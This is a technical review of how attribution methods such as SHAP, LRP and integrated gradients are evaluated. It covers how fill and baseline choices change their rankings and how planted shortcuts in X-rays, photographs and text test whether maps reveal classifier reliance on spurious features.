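The deletion score is one version of pixel flipping, a test of whether an attribution map puts the regions in the right order. The test removes regions from the image in the map's order, runs the classifier after each removal and averages the outputs. A good map should produce a low average if the most influential regions are removed first, and a high average if the least influential are removed first.

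The X-ray with a tag, a heart and lungs illustrates both versions. With the first fill from that example, removing the tag, then the heart and then the lungs gives outputs of 0.90 (the complete image), 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, which average 0.35. The opposite order gives 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.10, which average 0.65. A random order averages 0.49, so a map that ranks the tag first and the lungs last beats chance in both versions.

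However, the test also has to fill the removed regions, and the choice of fill can change which map scores better, even when the classifier and maps stay the same. Suppose removing the tag lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.30 with any fill. Removing the heart lowers it to 0.80 with ordinary tissue as the fill, but to 0.10 with a black square, because the square itself disrupts the classifier's prediction. After one removal, a map that ranks the tag first scores better with tissue (0.30 against 0.80), while a map that ranks the heart first scores better with black (0.10 against 0.30).

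Blücher and colleagues measured how often this kind of reversal happens. They ran pixel flipping on 100 random ImageNet photographs in 40 setups, combining five fills, four numbers of regions (25, 100, 500 and 5,000) and the two versions of ResNet-50. The fills were the dataset's mean colour, patches from random training images, a random colour from the image itself, Telea's interpolation and a diffusion model. In each setup, they ranked several gradient and propagation methods along with random maps.

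Removing the most influential regions first produced 17 different rankings in the 40 setups. Removing the least influential first produced 23. The results for three of the methods show how complete the reversal can be:

| Fill in the test | Ranking, most influential first | Ranking, least influential first |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from other images | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
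| Diffusion model | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Saliency is the size of the output's gradient at each pixel, and LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output backwards through the network's layers. Integrated gradients ranked first or last depending on the fill, and switching the order of removal also reversed its rank. Someone promoting a particular method could choose a setup that ranks it first.

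### Why the two orders of removal disagree

To explain the disagreement, Blücher and colleagues removed regions in random order and averaged the network's probability for the original class over the process. They call this average the R-OMS ("reference out-of-model-scope") score. A low score means that the probability drops quickly, even when the removed regions are unimportant.

This score limits what pixel flipping can detect. Suppose random removal gives an average of 0.10 with a fill that disturbs the network. A good map can lower this by at most 0.10 when the most influential regions are removed first, but can raise it by up to 0.90 when the least influential are removed first. With a gentler fill and a random average of 0.70, it can lower the average by at most 0.70 and raise it by at most 0.30. Removing the most influential regions first therefore works best with a gentle fill, and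 removing the least influential first works best with a disruptive one.

The measurements fit this account. As the R-OMS score rose, the differences between methods grew when the most influential regions were masked first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank when the least influential were masked first (−0.92). With the fills that disturbed the networks most, random maps outscored established attribution methods in both versions of the test.

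Blücher and colleagues propose subtracting one average from the other. In the X-ray example, this gives 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The difference is zero for a random map and can reach 1 with any fill. Subtracting reduced the number of different rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. For LRP, the variance across the 40 setups fell from 0.0110 and 0.0128 to 0.0005.

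However, a consistent ranking can still be wrong. With a black fill, the classifier that detects dark corners gives the same output after every removal. The difference between the two averages is then zero for every map, including one that correctly highlights the corners.

The R-OMS score has a similar weakness as a guide to choosing a fill. Blücher and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of reliable masking. The diffusion model had the highest scores, while patches from other images sharply lowered the classifier's confidence because they did not match the rest of the photograph. But a fill that left the image unchanged would also score very high, and a generator that repaints a hidden tag would raise the score by restoring the shortcut.

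The three simple fills (both single colours and the copied patches) preserved more of the original class when the regions were few and large. Telea's method and the diffusion model did better with many small regions, which are easier to complete from their surroundings.

Regions that follow object outlines raised the scores of the simple fills but made the task harder for Telea's method and the diffusion model. Blücher and colleagues connect the higher scores with the earlier finding by Rong and colleagues that the shape of a mask can reveal the class. The choice of fill influenced the R-OMS score most, followed by the number of regions and the network, and the shape of the regions influenced it least.

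### Shapley values computed with four fills

In the same study, Blücher and colleagues compared Shapley values directly. They divided each photograph into 25 regions, few enough for the estimates to converge, and computed the values for the standard ResNet-50 with four different fills. They then scored each set of values in tests with each of the four fills. The table gives the difference between each score and the score of the Shapley values whose fill matched the test. Each score combines both orders of removal.

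| Fill in the test | Shapley: mean colour | Shapley: patches from other images | Shapley: random image colour | Shapley: Telea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | −0.001 | −0.011 | −0.044 |
| Patches from other images | −0.065 | 0 | −0.061 | −0.072 |
| Random image colour | −0.007 | +0.002 | 0 | −0.036 |
| Telea | −0.070 | −0.048 | −0.062 | 0 |

Shapley values computed with Telea's method (SHAP's "inpaint_telea" option) came first in the Telea test and last in the other three. Pixel flipping uses only the order of the regions, so the fills must have changed that order for at least some photographs to produce different scores.

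Changing the fill had a moderate effect. In the Telea test, Shapley values scored 0.47 with the matching fill and 0.40 with the worst one. The best other methods were LRP, which scored 0.35, and a method that removes one region at a time, which scored 0.33. Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that Shapley values beat the other methods even with a mismatched fill. This is a fair reason to prefer Shapley values to gradient maps, but it does not help an analyst choose a fill. Values computed with a given fill should do well in a test with the same fill, since both use the same value function.

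The study also had no planted shortcut. A tag is usually small and at the edge of the image, so the choice of fill could change the tag's position in the order without changing these averages much.

### Two results from 2026 about baselines

Some newer results seem to show that the baseline hardly matters. In *TN-SHAP-G*, Heidari and Rabusseau (2026) describe a method for networks that classify molecules, with atoms in place of image regions. The method runs the network on a sample of coalitions, fits a compact model to the outputs and computes Shapley values from that model. They tested it with three baselines, replacing the features of masked atoms with the molecule's average, with zeros or with ones. On 30 molecules of at most 20 atoms for each baseline, they reported cosine similarities of 0.997, 0.976 and 0.998, where 1 means that two sets of values have the same proportions.

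But the figures compare the estimated values with the exact values for the same baseline. They show that the method estimates accurately with all three baselines, not whether the baselines produce similar values. Suppose the exact values for two regions are (1, 0) with one fill and (0, 1) with another, and the estimates are (0.99, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.99). Each estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its exact values, even though all the credit moves from one region to the other when the fill changes.

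The choice of baseline did seem to change what the method had to explain. The standard deviation of the network's output over the coalitions had a mean of 0.20 with average features and 0.24 with zeros, but 6.45 with ones. The estimates of how pairs of atoms act together were also less accurate with ones, where the similarity was 0.72, compared with about 0.87 for the other two baselines.

In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) explain networks that predict physical processes, such as the spread of heat or the flow of air, from values on a grid. They draw 10,000 random coalitions and add up the attributions of the visible points in each. Their faithfulness score measures how well these sums predict the network's real outputs, with 1 being perfect.

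This check computes the real outputs with the same baseline as the attributions. Two baselines can therefore both give high faithfulness but different maps, because each map fits its own value function. Even with one baseline, a high score does not guarantee a correct map, since errors at individual points can cancel when the check adds up hundreds of them. For a heat equation on 1,024 grid points, one sampling method for Shapley values had a median faithfulness of 0.994, but its values had a median correlation of only 0.18 with reference values that used far more model calls.

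Both settings also differ considerably from an image with a masked region. The molecule classifier receives a short list of features for each atom, so masking leaves no visible seam or outline. Stiller and colleagues used zero as the default baseline on ten of their twelve datasets. For some physical quantities, zero means that nothing is there, whereas a black square in a photograph is an object that the network may recognise.

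### How often the top region changes

People looking for a shortcut on a map usually start with the brightest region, so they need to know how often a different fill would change which region ranks first. The scores from Blücher and colleagues cannot show this because they average over the order of all 25 regions. Agarwal and Nguyen compared whole maps using image similarity and rank correlation, and Covert and colleagues compared the network's predictions under different kinds of masking.

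The closest measurement comes from Jain and colleagues, who compared LIME maps by the Jaccard similarity of their top k patches. With k = 1, the similarity is 1 if two maps have the same top patch and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of comparisons in which the top patch stayed the same. They plotted the similarity for a range of k, and for the ResNet it was close to chance. However, they used LIME with small patches, and the share could be much lower or higher for SHAP with larger regions.

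Changing the fill can greatly change a region's Shapley value without changing which region ranks highest. In the three-region X-ray, filling masked regions with patches that sometimes contained a tag halved the tag's Shapley value, but it was still the highest of the three.

An analyst can measure how often the fill changes a particular classifier's top region by computing SHAP maps of a few hundred images with two fills, using the same regions and sampled coalitions, and counting the images whose top region differs. Comparing two runs with the same fill but different random coalitions shows how many of these changes sampling error alone would produce. If the top region differs in 30% of images between fills and in 25% between runs with the same fill, the analyst needs more coalitions before drawing any conclusion about the fill.

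## Classifiers trained to rely on a planted shortcut

The comparisons of fills could show that two maps differ but not which one is correct, because the right answer was unknown. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a shortcut. They add an artefact to the images of one class, train a classifier on the resulting dataset, verify that it uses the artefact, and then check whether the attribution falls on it.

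### Planting the artefact and verifying reliance

In a dataset from *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures in ten classes) on a photographic background from CIFAR-10. The planted shortcut is a coloured patch, a type of background that goes with the class, or a colour tint over the whole image. It matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set keeps the correlation from training. Another assigns the shortcut at random, so it matches the class in 10% of images.

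The difference in accuracy between the two test sets indicates how much the classifier relies on the shortcut. With a 95% correlation, a classifier that used only the patch would classify 95% of the first set correctly and 10% of the second. A classifier that did not use the patch would be about equally accurate on both.

This check is needed because a classifier trained on tagged images may never learn to use the tag if the hearts alone allow nearly perfect predictions. A map that gives the tag no weight would then be correct.

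### Tags, bright lines and obstructions on chest X-rays

In 2023, Sun and colleagues tested SHAP's partition explainer on classifiers that detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from CheXpert. They planted three artefacts, each in separate training sets: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those caused by foreign material in the equipment's light path, and a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image, which they had noticed in many real CheXpert images. They added the artefact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the images with enlarged hearts and to none of the normal ones. The test images had the artefact in the same proportion.

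No images of normal hearts received the tag, so even in the 20% version every tagged image shows an enlarged heart, though real tags are rarely this reliable. A classifier can learn that the tag always means an enlarged heart and still judge untagged images by the heart.

The classifier was a ResNet-50. Its AUROC rose with the proportion of artefacts and was almost 1 at 100%, although it had not necessarily become better at recognising enlarged hearts. Sun and colleagues explained its predictions with the partition explainer, LIME, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation (a modified gradient map) and Gifsplanation, which generates versions of the image that would change the prediction. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier from the same research group that bases its predictions on attribution maps it produces.

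They used two scores. *Confounder sensitivity* is the share of the artefact's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution:

confounder sensitivity = artefact pixels in the top 10% / all artefact pixels.

If a tag has 400 pixels and 300 of them are in the top 10%, the score is 0.75. A random map would score about 0.10. High attribution elsewhere in the image does not directly lower the score, because other regions may also matter.

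The other score is the normalised cross-correlation between a method's maps of the same X-ray with and without the artefact. Identical maps score 1. If the artefact changes the prediction, the maps should differ, so a low score is good. But random maps would also score low, so this score means little without the confounder sensitivity.

Sun and colleagues scored at most 100 images per test, and only images whose predicted class depended on whether the artefact was present. The classifier therefore relied on the artefact in every scored image. This rule also excludes images where the artefact raised the probability of an enlarged heart, for example from 0.55 to 0.95, without changing the predicted class.

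The rule also undermines the control condition. Sun and colleagues write that an ideal method would have a confounder sensitivity of 0 if no training image had the artefact. However, this condition scores only images where the artefact changed the prediction anyway, so a correct map should give the artefact some weight. Some results for the 100% condition are missing because no image's prediction flipped. That is odd for a classifier that supposedly depends on the artefact, and the paper does not explain it.

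SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal on the two scores. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. Guided backpropagation had similar confounder sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the artefact. The poor results for gradient methods agree with what Adebayo and colleagues found on hand and knee X-rays.

Sun and colleagues recommend SHAP over the other post-hoc methods for checking an ordinary classifier. Their results support this for tags, but the comparison with Attri-Net is harder to interpret because SHAP explained the ResNet, while Attri-Net explained its own predictions. In the example maps, SHAP tended to highlight only the artefact, while Attri-Net also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart. The maps may differ because the two classifiers used different features.

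### Why SHAP struggled with the lines

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of SHAP's regions. A small tag is more likely to fit inside one region, while a line crosses many.

If a 224 × 224 image is divided into regions of 28 × 28 pixels, the top 10% of pixels covers 6.4 regions. A tag of 40 × 10 pixels that lies across two regions has a confounder sensitivity of 1 if both rank highest. A line two pixels wide that runs from top to bottom passes through eight regions. Even if all eight rank above the rest, only 80% of their pixels fit into the top 10%, so the sensitivity is about 0.8. With two such lines in different columns of regions, it is about 0.4.

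The line also makes up only 7% of the pixels in each region it crosses. If any one piece of the line is enough to trigger the classifier, SHAP divides the credit equally among the eight regions. The resulting map shows a broad, faint band of mostly ordinary tissue, which a viewer may not recognise as a line.

The fill may have contributed too. Sun and colleagues report using default parameters for all methods, but SHAP's image masker has no default fill and they do not name the one they used. A black fill would remove both the line and the tag. An interpolation fill could partly redraw a hidden piece of the line from the visible pieces above and below it, as it does with a half-masked tag, but it could not restore a tag that lies completely inside one region.

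The experiment therefore cannot show how much of SHAP's difficulty came from the regions and how much from the fill. Someone could find out by explaining the same classifiers again with the same regions but two different fills.

### Birds and dogs on planted backgrounds

A background is a much larger shortcut than a tag. In 2020, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* trained a classifier on images of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The classifier could choose a class from the background alone, and was right on 97% of test images that showed only sky or bamboo.

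The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with two reference maps, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. The first reference gives all the weight to the background and none to the animal. KernelSHAP scored 0.58 against this reference, and the best method scored 0.70. The second reference also gives the animal no weight, but it weights the background according to the map that the same method produced for the background without the animal. KernelSHAP scored 0.78 against this one, the lowest of the 15, and the highest score was 0.98. Random maps scored almost zero, and the researchers concluded that the methods can reveal a spurious background.

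A high score on the second reference mainly shows that a method's own maps are consistent with each other. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 on this reference but only 0.08 on the other. Its map of the background hardly changed when the animal appeared, but it looked very different from an even highlight over the whole background.

The 97% accuracy also doesn't prove that the classifier ignored the animals. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a model trained on this dataset could reach high accuracy on the backgrounds alone, the animals alone, and both together. A map that attributed some of the prediction to the animal might therefore be correct, but it would score lower against either reference.

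*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* includes a user test of three gradient methods, but not of SHAP. The 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the classifier's predictions and maps from the gradient methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings with the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one trained with a spurious background.

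Most participants noticed that the second classifier's maps did not highlight what they had expected. But across all the faults tested, participants relied mainly on the predictions, and a classifier that uses a shortcut still gets most familiar images right.

### Random labels that force the classifier to use the artefact

Zhou and colleagues wanted to be certain of what their classifiers used, so they took photographs of two similar bird species and randomly relabelled each photograph as positive or negative. This meant the birds no longer predicted the label. They then added an artefact to the positive images, so the artefact was the only useful clue.

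More generally, suppose each image keeps its original label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. A classifier that ignores the artefact then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). For r = 0.5, this is 50%, and the probability that such a classifier gets at least 190 of 200 test images right is about 10⁻⁴⁴. A classifier with 95% accuracy on those images must therefore use the artefact.

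Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with a random pair of species and one of five artefacts: a watermark, blurring, noise, a brightness change or a hue shift. For the 70 networks whose accuracy exceeded 95%, they computed the share of the total absolute attribution that fell within the area the artefact could alter. Since nothing else predicted the label, this share should have been close to 100%.

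SHAP did best of the five methods tested. The others were LIME, Grad-CAM and two gradient methods. On average, SHAP placed 69% of its attribution in an area that covered 40% of the image. A random map would have placed 40% there, so SHAP's result was about halfway between chance and perfect.

The type of artefact made a large difference. For watermarks, the share of SHAP attribution on the artefact rose during training as the network became more accurate and thus more reliant on it. For the other artefacts, the trend was weak or noisy. SHAP also gave more attribution to watermarks in larger type, although the networks relied on small ones just as much. This is a drawback because people are most likely to overlook small watermarks without an attribution map.

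Methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark when it is present and predicts the negative class otherwise. They add that methods that alter the image can hide a watermark more easily than create one.

The absence of a watermark is hard for SHAP to detect because of the fill used for hidden regions. If the fill has no watermark, an empty corner matches it and gets a Shapley value of zero. But suppose the fill comes from other images chosen at random, half of which have the watermark, and the classifier outputs 1 for a watermark and 0 otherwise. Hiding the empty corner then raises the average output to 0.5, so the corner's Shapley value is −0.5. An analyst therefore needs a fill that sometimes contains the watermark to explain a negative prediction.

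In another 120 runs, Zhou and colleagues varied r from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds regained some or all of their predictive power. They used Shapley values to divide a classifier's gain in accuracy over guessing between the artefact and the rest of the image. For a perfect classifier, the total gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The artefact adds 0.5 if it comes first and at least 1 − r if it comes second, so its share is at least

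½[0.5 + (1 − r)] / 0.5 = 1.5 − r.

With r = 0.8, for example, the artefact should get at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, in line with this formula, but its attribution to the other artefacts did not. Zhou and colleagues find this concerning because SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values. But the formula divides a classifier's accuracy over many images, whereas SHAP divides the classifier's output on a single image with a particular fill, so the two can disagree even if SHAP's estimates are exact.

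### A network with weights set by hand

Random labels prove that a classifier uses something in the area of the artefact, but not which pixels it uses. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that used only some of the informative objects planted in its training images. The objects were in the centre and at the edge, and the network reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge.

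Zhang and colleagues include Zhou and colleagues' method among those that cannot guarantee what a network uses. The criticism is right about individual pixels but not about the area as a whole, which is all that Zhou and colleagues scored. The criticism is more serious for confounder sensitivity. If a classifier recognises a tag by one of its ten letters, a correct map would highlight only that letter and score about 0.10, but a coarse region covering the whole tag would score 1.

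To avoid this uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand instead of training it. The network counts the pixels of several colours and predicts the most common one. Each pixel of a counted colour raises that colour's probability and lowers the probability of the others. The background, a very dark grey (20, 20, 20), has no effect. The correct attribution of every pixel is therefore known.

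The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels that receive attribution. A method passed if it scored at least 0.5. DeepSHAP passed when they ignored the sign of the attributions, but failed when they scored positive and negative ones separately. It found the relevant pixels but often gave neighbouring pixels of similar colour opposite signs. If the same happened with a hospital tag, the map would highlight the tag without showing whether it raised or lowered the predicted probability of disease.

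Two other methods, integrated gradients and one that hides a patch at a time, passed when the baseline was the true background colour and failed when it was pure black. The two colours differ by only 20 of 255 brightness levels, a difference few people would notice.

Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the network that responds erratically to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might respond to an off-distribution input. They then ranked the attribution methods with a test that inserts pixels in order of attribution, and compared this ranking with the correct one. The correlation was 0.42 for the network without this erratic behaviour and only 0.02 for the network with it. For a test that deletes pixels, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.47, respectively. Erratic responses to masked images can therefore undermine both the attribution maps and the tests used to check them.

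The network is artificial, and DeepSHAP differs from the partition explainer and KernelSHAP. The results show that a slightly wrong baseline can spoil a map, but they don't measure how often this happens with SHAP on trained classifiers.

### A weak shortcut behind traffic signs

Most planted shortcuts predict the class almost perfectly. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, studied a weaker shortcut, in which the background narrows down the possible traffic signs but never identifies one. They generated synthetic images of 82 types of German traffic sign, either in their most likely surroundings or in random ones. In its most likely surroundings, a sign that warns of wild animals would stand in the countryside and one that warns of children in a town.

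Sielemann and colleagues trained three types of network on both kinds of images, with three degrees of camera variation. They then ran KernelSHAP with a 7 × 7 grid of regions and 1,000 masked copies per image, and filled the masked regions with zeros. For each attribution map, they calculated the share of the positive attribution that fell on the sign.

For ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional network, the share of attribution that fell on the object was 65.9% after training on frontal views with random backgrounds and 63.3% after training with likely backgrounds. The share was lower with likely backgrounds in eight of the nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points. Each average came from 16,400 images, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference. But the shift is too small to see in a few maps, especially since about a third of the attribution fell on the background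 even when the background carried no information.

The shift may be small because the networks hardly needed the shortcut. After training with likely backgrounds, ConvNeXt-Small correctly classified 99.89% of test images with likely backgrounds and 99.80% of those with random ones. If accuracy is a fair measure of reliance, SHAP correctly indicated that the network relied only slightly on the background. But with accuracies this close to 100%, the background could have changed many probabilities without changing the predicted sign.

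A harmless change to the task had a larger effect. The table gives ConvNeXt-Small's results on triangular signs after training with medium camera variation:

| Training images | Attribution on the sign |
|---|---|
| All 82 signs, random backgrounds | 61.6% |
| All 82 signs, likely backgrounds | 58.3% |
| 25 triangular signs, likely backgrounds | 65.7% |

Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network has to compare a sign with its background to recognise the sign's shape, and that this comparison is less useful if all the signs are triangular. A developer who rejected every classifier with less than 63% of its attribution on the sign would reject the network trained on random backgrounds and accept the one trained on triangular signs with likely backgrounds. Averaging thousands of attribution maps can reveal a weak shortcut, but only if the average is compared with that of a classifier trained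 on the same task without the shortcut.

### Shortcuts in text

To hide a word from a text classifier, the analyst has to delete it or replace it with another token, the unit of text that the model processes. In 2022, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers and found that changing LIME's masking token changed which shortcuts it identified. Because they knew which words they had planted, they could check LIME's results against them. This makes their finding more direct evidence than the image studies that only showed that different fills produce different maps.

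Researchers can also look for a planted shortcut inside the model. In 2025, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts for the reviews' sentiment. They found parts of the network that focus on the names and shift its prediction towards a label before it has processed the whole review. They traced these early decisions back to the words that caused them, which does not require hiding any words.

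In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied SHAP to the internal features of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They obtained these features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the model's internal activity using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a simple classifier to predict a sentence's sentiment from these features and used SHAP to divide the classifier's output among the features.

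The cases with a known answer came from edited sentence pairs. Some edits deleted the only word that expressed sentiment, and others added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence. The test measured whether SHAP ranked the features whose activity had changed above randomly chosen ones. The AUROC was 0.520 for deleted words, close to chance, and 0.792 for added clauses.

This resembles the finding that SHAP detects the presence of a watermark better than its absence, but the cause may be different. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so none stands out. For added clauses, SHAP values averaged over other sentences gave the same AUROC of 0.792, so the good result may only show that the clauses activated features that are generally important for sentiment. The model had no planted shortcut, so the study shows how well SHAP traces a known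 change, not how well it finds shortcuts.

The study also compared SHAP's ranking of features with the effect of changing each feature inside the language model. The correlation was only about 0.28, even though SHAP's ranking matched those of two gradient methods much more closely. The gap may arise partly because SHAP explained the sentiment classifier, while the effects were measured by how much higher GPT-2 scored "wonderful" than "awful" as the next word. Still, agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that any of them is correct.

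### What a planted shortcut can prove

If a map highlights a planted artefact and researchers have verified that the classifier relies on it, the method can reveal that kind of artefact with the fill and regions they used. This test doesn't measure how often the method would reveal a shortcut in a classifier nobody had tampered with.

The design works best for artefacts that are easy to outline, because the scores require a known area. A colour tint covers the whole image, so by Zhou and colleagues' measure every map, even a random one, would place 100% of its attribution in the right area. Researchers can still plant a tint and check that the classifier uses it, but they cannot test whether a map points to it.

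Small artefacts are also easier to remove cleanly than a bamboo forest that fills most of the picture. Researchers can compare the same X-ray with and without a small tag and be fairly sure that nothing else has changed. Sun and colleagues' rule for selecting images depends on this comparison.

Knowing the planted shortcut in advance makes finding it look easier than it would be in practice. With a 7 × 7 grid, a region that ranks fourth out of 49 is in the top 10%, so the explanation would get a perfect confounder sensitivity score if the tag fits inside that region. An analyst who did not know about the tag would see several bright regions and might investigate the three brighter ones first. If the shortcut were a subtle difference in texture, the analyst might look at the right region and see nothing unusual.

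Zhou and colleagues recommend using planted shortcuts for a "dry run" before explaining the real classifier. For example, a hospital could randomise the labels of some of its X-rays, add a faint tag to one class, and train a classifier on them. It could then explain that classifier using the fill and regions it plans to use for the real one. If the map doesn't highlight the tag, the hospital can try another fill or smaller regions. If the map highlights the tag in 95 of 100 images, the hospital can estimate a 95% detection rate for similar tags that a classifier relies on completely. It would need separate trials for fainter tags, weaker correlations, and other artefacts, such as a scanner slightly darkening one side of the image.

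## False alarms and shortcuts nobody suspects

A dry run like this gives the hospital a detection rate. To interpret a bright tag on a real map, the hospital also needs the false alarm rate, which is how often maps highlight a tag the classifier ignores. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its classifier relies on the tag, and then sees a map that highlights the tag. If maps do this for 95% of classifiers that rely on the tag and 5% of those that don't, the probability rises to 95%. If the false alarm rate is 90% instead of 5%, the probability rises only to 51%.

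### The horse classifier and its missing control

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known attribution map of a shortcut. It examines two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique based on statistics of small image features. Both recognised horses well. But for some horse photographs, the LRP map of the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small text tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that the tags appeared mainly on horse photographs.

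The "Clever Hans" of the title was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that Hans was reading the faces of the people questioning him, and could not answer when he didn't see one.

Besides producing the map, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photographs to test whether the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs made the classifier's evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". These results show that the classifier relied on the tag, whether or not the map can be trusted.

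The missing control was a Fisher vector classifier trained on the same photographs with the tags removed or spread evenly across the classes. If the corner was dark in this classifier's maps of tagged horses, the original map would have reflected something the original classifier had learned. If the corner was highlighted there too, the bright letters alone would have been enough to produce the highlight, and the original map would have led to a real shortcut partly by luck.

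The deep network was a partial control. Cutting out the tag hardly changed its output, and its LRP map highlighted the horse and rider instead, so LRP does not highlight this tag for every classifier. But the two classifiers process images very differently, and the maps may have differed for reasons unrelated to the tag.

The deep network also used a shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the researchers had added at the borders to make the images square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, like the sky. The researchers had looked through maps for all 20 classes without noticing the problem. They found it only with SpRAy, the method that clusters large numbers of maps, and then confirmed that changing the padding strongly affected the output.

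### The same watermark with and without a link to the label

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran the missing control on photographs of cats and dogs. They used 4,800 photographs of each animal, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, to make three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a light, translucent watermark with a logo and some text. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, and in the third, no image did. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

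The AUROC figures show which networks used the watermark to tell the classes apart:

| Training data | Confounded test data | Balanced test data | Test data without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data did much worse when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs. The networks trained on balanced data did about equally well on all three test sets.

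Clark and colleagues then explained predictions for the same test photographs with and without the watermark. They used GradientSHAP, integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, which is a modified gradient map. They took the absolute value of every attribution and calculated

relative importance = mean attribution per watermark pixel / mean attribution per pixel in the whole image.

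A value of 2 means that the pixels in the watermark area get twice the average. GradientSHAP gave these averages for cats, and the results for dogs were similar:

| Training data | Photograph with watermark | Same photograph without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.87 | 1.10 |
| Balanced | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| No watermarks | 2.38 | 1.16 |

The watermark stood out for all three groups of networks, most of all for those trained on images without watermarks. An edge filter, which uses no classifier, gave 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it.

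Across all three groups, the presence of the watermark explained 63% of the variance in GradientSHAP's relative importance, and the training data explained 10%. For the confounded and balanced networks alone, the figures were 68% and 2%. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly reflect salience (how strongly something stands out in the image) rather than what the network has learned.

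The 2% figure understates how informative the maps are. It is a share of the variance across photographs with and without the watermark, and the large gap between those two groups makes up most of the total. Someone wondering about a bright tag already knows the tag is there, so the relevant comparison is among watermarked photographs alone. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that, among these, the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 10% of the variance. If one map were picked at random from each type of training, the confounded networks' map would have the higher relative importance in about two out of three cases, compared with one in two by chance. That is far too weak to judge a classifier by one map, and even this may be optimistic for a single classifier, because the published figures average over five networks.

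The networks trained without watermarks are a less clear case of false alarms. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test photographs had a watermark, and to 0.85 when most of the watermarked photographs were of dogs. Although these networks could not have learned the watermark as a shortcut, it affected their outputs, so the maps correctly gave it some weight. One reason for the effect may be that the watermark covers 12% of the image and partly hides what is underneath.

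The balanced networks are a better test because their performance hardly depended on the watermark. But Clark and colleagues point out that such a network may still use the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath, which would make those pixels suppressors. Adding the watermark would then change many intermediate results but leave the final output about the same.

### How much the baseline explains

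Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with an inverted colour encoding, in which 0 stood for the lightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The photographs contained the same information, and networks trained on the inverted values performed about as well. But GradientSHAP now gave the watermark area less relative importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, even for the confounded networks, which relied on the watermark.

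The GradientSHAP baseline described in the paper's methods section is a likely explanation. Every value in the baseline image was 0, which is black in the ordinary encoding and therefore far from the light watermark. In the inverted encoding, 0 is white, which is close to the watermark.

In a linear network, a pixel's attribution is weight × (value − baseline). Suppose the watermark lightens a pixel from 0.3 to 0.8 on the ordinary scale, and the network's score rises by w per unit of brightness. On the inverted scale, the pixel goes from 0.7 to 0.2 and its weight is −w.

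| Encoding | Baseline | Attribution without watermark | Attribution with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Black | 0.3w | 0.8w |
| Inverted | White | −0.7w | −0.2w |

The watermark raises the pixel's attribution by 0.5w in both rows, which is exactly its effect on the score. The result reverses only when we take absolute values. For w = 1, the absolute value rises from 0.3 to 0.8 in the first row and falls from 0.7 to 0.2 in the second. So in a linear network, using a zero baseline and taking absolute values is enough to reverse the result.

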